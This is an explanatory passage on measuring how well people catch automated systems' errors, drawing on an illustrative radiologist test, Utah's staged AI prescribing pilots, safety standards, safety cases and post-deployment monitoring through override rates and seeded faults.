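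A designer can't assume that more automation will leave an operator with time to supervise it. A questionnaire may not reveal that operators lack this time, so testers should also give them a second task and see whether their performance on it drops.

#### Comparisons with the person and the machine alone

A joint result means little without comparisons. These invented results show what a full test of a radiologist and her software could reveal.

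| Arrangement | Cancers missed |
|---|---|
| Radiologist alone, all cancers | 20% |
| Software alone, all cancers | 10% |
| Radiologist alone, on seeded cases | 25% |
| Radiologist who sees a false all-clear, on the same seeded cases | 55% |

The last two rows matter most. The seeded cases are only a little harder than average for the radiologist when she works alone, but the false all-clear more than doubles her misses. If the hospital relies on her to catch the software's errors, about 5.5% of cancers will get past both of them, nearly three times the 2% expected if their errors were independent. The hospital can now use a measured figure in place of THERP's "high" or "moderate". Hiding the software's answer until she has read the scan might help, and the hospital can repeat the test to find out.

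Testing people and machines together is most useful before the design is final. Idaho National Laboratory recommends validating control rooms throughout the design process as well as at the end. A team that first tests with real operators a month before launch can do little more than add a warning or more training, even if the results show that a different machine is needed.

### The prescription pilot in Utah

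Some evidence can come only from real use. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne, with human review that loosens in stages. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the stages.

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out.
2. For a stage covering 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself, and a physician reviews them afterwards each day.
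3. After that, a physician reviews a sample each week.

The risk is modest. The system can choose only from approved treatments that patients apply to the skin. Under rules the state calls hard stops, it must turn away or refer minors, people who are pregnant or breastfeeding, and people with severe acne, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

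The state's description of the stages is stricter about the first, when two independent physicians must approve every prescription, but looser about the later ones, when reviews are weekly and then monthly, with a sample of at least 10%. To leave the first stage, a system must reach at least 95% agreement with physicians and miss no hard stops "across hundreds of cases".

#### What a clean record would prove

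Suppose physicians review the first 100 prescriptions and find no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero, because a system with a 1% error rate has a 37% chance of making no errors in 100 prescriptions.

Statisticians can use a record with no errors to set an upper limit on the error rate, above which such a record would be surprising. If *p* is the error rate and the *n* cases are independent, the chance of no errors is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit of about 3/*n*, which is 3% for 100 cases.

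That assumes the physicians catch every error. If they catch only a share *c*, the limit rises to about 3/(*cn*).

| Reviewed cases with no error found | Limit if reviewers catch every error | Limit if they catch 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 5% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1% |

Two physicians would catch more errors than one. If each catches 60% of errors and their misses are independent, together they catch 84%, and the limit for 100 cases is about 3.5%. If their misses have what THERP calls high dependence, they catch 72%, and the limit is about 4%.

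These limits are reasonable for acne cream, where most errors are easy to reverse. The same 100 clean cases would be poor evidence for a system that prescribes blood thinners, because a 5% error rate could kill people. Utah's office says it requires more evidence as the possible harm increases.

#### Why the real limits could be higher

The first 100 patients may not be independent or typical. If they are mostly young adults with mild acne, we can learn little from them about anyone else. If only 10 of 300 applicants should have triggered a hard stop, and the system turned away all 10, it could still miss up to 26% of such people. Auditors could quickly get a better estimate by submitting a few hundred invented applications that should trigger a stop. The state says independent auditors will stress-test the guardrails, and this test belongs in that work.

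Utah met a similar problem in an earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that the pilot covered 192 drugs, and that physicians would review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Under the original rule, 250 prescriptions of any kind were enough to move to the next stage, so a rarely used drug could have advanced with almost no evidence specific to it. The state now requires 250 prescriptions within each group of drugs. If reviewers found no errors in those 250, that would suggest an error rate of at most about 1.2% for the group.

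Agreement with physicians is also different from accuracy. Nolla says clinicians agreed with over 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. If they saw the recommendation before deciding, some of that agreement may come from overreliance. Small samples also make the agreement rate uncertain. If physicians agreed with 95 of 100 prescriptions, just enough to pass, the true disagreement rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%.

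The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical licensing board, reports that Doctronic's reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This comparison is more useful than a fixed 95% agreement rate, because physicians often disagree about treatment for good reasons. The comparison would be stronger if one physician in each pair chose a treatment without seeing the AI's choice. The presentation also reports that the system generally erred on the side of caution.

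The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires Doctronic to report agreement rates separately for the renewals its AI approves and those it refuses. This is sensible because a wrong approval can injure the patient, while a needless refusal usually leads only to a phone call. A single combined rate could be very high even if the AI had made a run of dangerous approvals.

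The medical board has raised concerns about how the state supervises its prescribing pilots. The move from approval in the first stage to review after the fact in the second deserves the most attention, because a review can reveal a fault and protect later patients, but the patient whose case is reviewed may already have used the medicine. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla is fully responsible for monitoring its system and may not use its terms of service to escape liability for harm.

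### What technical standards require

A company that wants to do this work has several standards to follow, and they differ in how much they require it to find out about people. Five of the best known are these:

- **ISO 21448** (2022), an international standard for hazards in road vehicles that arise without any part breaking.
- **UL 4600** (third edition, 2023), a US standard for autonomous products, chiefly vehicles without a human driver.
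- **EASA's concept paper on machine learning** (second issue, 2024), guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency on AI that assists or works with people.
- **NUREG-0711** (third revision, 2012), which the NRC uses to review the human side of nuclear plant designs.
- **The AI Risk Management Framework** (version 1.0, 2023), voluntary guidance for any kind of AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

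| Document | What the developer or user should examine | Main weakness on human performance |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road | The developer must decide how much misuse to expect |
| UL 4600 | Risks to and from everyone around the vehicle, including passengers and maintenance staff | It is written for vehicles that no driver supervises |
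| EASA concept paper | How people and AI share tasks, what explanations users need, and how the design limits human error | It is guidance for an approval process that is still developing |
| NUREG-0711 | Twelve elements, from dividing the functions to testing crews and monitoring them afterwards | It was written for large conventional reactors |
| NIST framework | Who oversees the system and whether operators are proficient | It is voluntary and prescribes no particular test |

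NUREG-0711 is the most complete approach. The designer identifies the human actions that matter most for safety, designs the displays, procedures and training around them, tests the complete system with crews, and keeps monitoring their performance. An assessment of MCAS that followed NUREG-0711 would have listed "cut power to the stabiliser motor" as an important human action and tested whether pilots took it during the alerts that accompany a sensor fault.

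The NRC is now adapting its approach to new reactors. Its *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026) notes that some may run fully autonomously, with few or no operators on site. It tells reviewers to focus on the features that matter most for safety and are likely to make human actions difficult. In January 2026, the NRC also published a new edition of its companion guidelines for control-room displays (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026).

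A lighter review makes sense for a small reactor that cools itself. But it would be a mistake for a designer to use high automation as a reason to test people less. Bainbridge's argument applies to this kind of plant, because the few actions left to people could be rare, urgent and unfamiliar.

None of the five sets a general minimum for the share of a machine's errors that a person must catch. A single minimum would make little sense, because a 60% catch rate might be more than enough for acne cream but far too low for a reactor. But the developer should have to state the catch rate that its own design depends on.

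#### Building the argument

UL 4600 requires a safety case, which is a good place to state that figure. A hospital that lets one radiologist read low-risk scans could write the part of its safety case about her as follows.

1. **Claim:** she catches at least half of the cancers that the software wrongly scores as low risk.
2. **Evidence:** radiologists caught 62 of 100 seeded cancers during ordinary work.
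3. **Conditions:** they read no more than 50 scans an hour, and the software was the current version.
4. **What would defeat the claim:** natural misses are harder to see than the seeded ones, or readers had guessed which scans were tests.
5. **Response:** if the catch rate falls below half, two radiologists read every scan until it recovers.

With 62 of 100 caught, the true rate is probably between 52% and 71%, so the evidence narrowly supports the claim. Writing the argument out this way lets a reviewer challenge a specific step. Boeing's assumption that pilots would act immediately would have been much harder to defend if someone had been required to fill in the second line.

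A safety case can also become a formality. After a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that its safety case was full of errors. The people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. The fourth line of the example is a partial remedy, because the writers must state there how they could be wrong. That line works better if someone with no stake in the approval writes it.

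### Monitoring a system in use

A safety case describes the people and the machine as they were when tested. Afterwards, staff leave, workloads grow and the machine changes, so the organisation using the machine has to keep measuring how they perform together.

The override rate, which is how often people reject the machine's output, is simple to collect but easy to misread. If it falls from 8% to 3%, the machine may have improved or people may have stopped checking. Seeded faults, which are errors inserted on purpose to see whether people catch them, can help tell these apart.

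| Override rate | Share of seeded faults caught | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Steady | The machine makes fewer errors, or its cases have become easier |
| Falls | Falls | People are checking less |
| Rises | Steady | The machine has got worse, or its cases have become harder |
| Rises | Falls | People reject more output but choose badly, perhaps from distrust or overload |

An organisation should look at these figures for each site and shift as well as overall, because a good average can hide a night shift that approves everything. It should be careful about using them to punish individuals. A radiologist who expects a reprimand for each missed test may start recalling far too many women.

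Sampling also finds faults more slowly than people might expect. Suppose a prescribing system issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, a new fault causes errors in 10 of them, and physicians review a random 10% and catch 60% of the errors they see. They have a 46% chance of finding the fault in the first month. After three months the chance is 84%, but by then about 30 patients have received a bad prescription. Complaints, pharmacists' queries and automatic checks for unusual patterns could reveal the fault sooner.

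Utah requires companies to report a severe adverse event or critical failure within 24 hours, and to pause autonomous prescribing and return to full human review. This is a good rule, but it only works if enough physicians are available at short notice. A company that has moved from reviewing every prescription to reviewing 10% may have let go of the reviewers it no longer needed. It should rehearse the return to full review before an emergency requires it.

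#### Near misses

Near misses are often the best warning, because they show a real failure that people happened to stop. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the crew experienced the fault that later caused the crash, but they saved the aircraft. After landing, the captain told an engineer about the speed and altitude alerts and a warning light. Indonesian investigators later found that the aircraft's log did not mention the shaking control column or the procedure the crew had used to stop the stabiliser, and the next crew took off without knowing what had worked.

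A useful incident report records what the person did as well as what the machine did. If a nurse notices that a pump has calculated ten times the right dose, the hospital should find out how she noticed. She may have relied on a habit that new staff lack, or on a paper chart that the hospital plans to stop using.

#### After an update

A software update can make the joint system worse even if it makes the software more accurate. Suppose the old version makes 100 errors in a month. A radiologist who knows its weaknesses catches 60, so 40 get through. The new version makes 80 errors, but 50 of them are of a kind she has never seen. She catches 18 of the 30 familiar errors and 10 of the 50 new ones, so 52 get through.

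In 2019 experiments by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, updates that made an AI more accurate could still harm the performance of people who had learned when to trust the old version. Developers should therefore publish an update's new errors as well as its overall accuracy. The hospital should repeat the seeded-fault test with those errors before it relaxes any review, and should treat the radiologists' earlier catch rate as out of date.

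Repeating an assessment helps only if the new one tests the doubtful assumption. In March 2016, Boeing decided to extend MCAS to lower speeds, and pilots evaluated the revised system in a simulator. Boeing concluded that the hazard was still "major". According to the NTSB, none of Boeing's simulator tests had examined how pilots would respond while facing all the alerts that a sensor failure causes.
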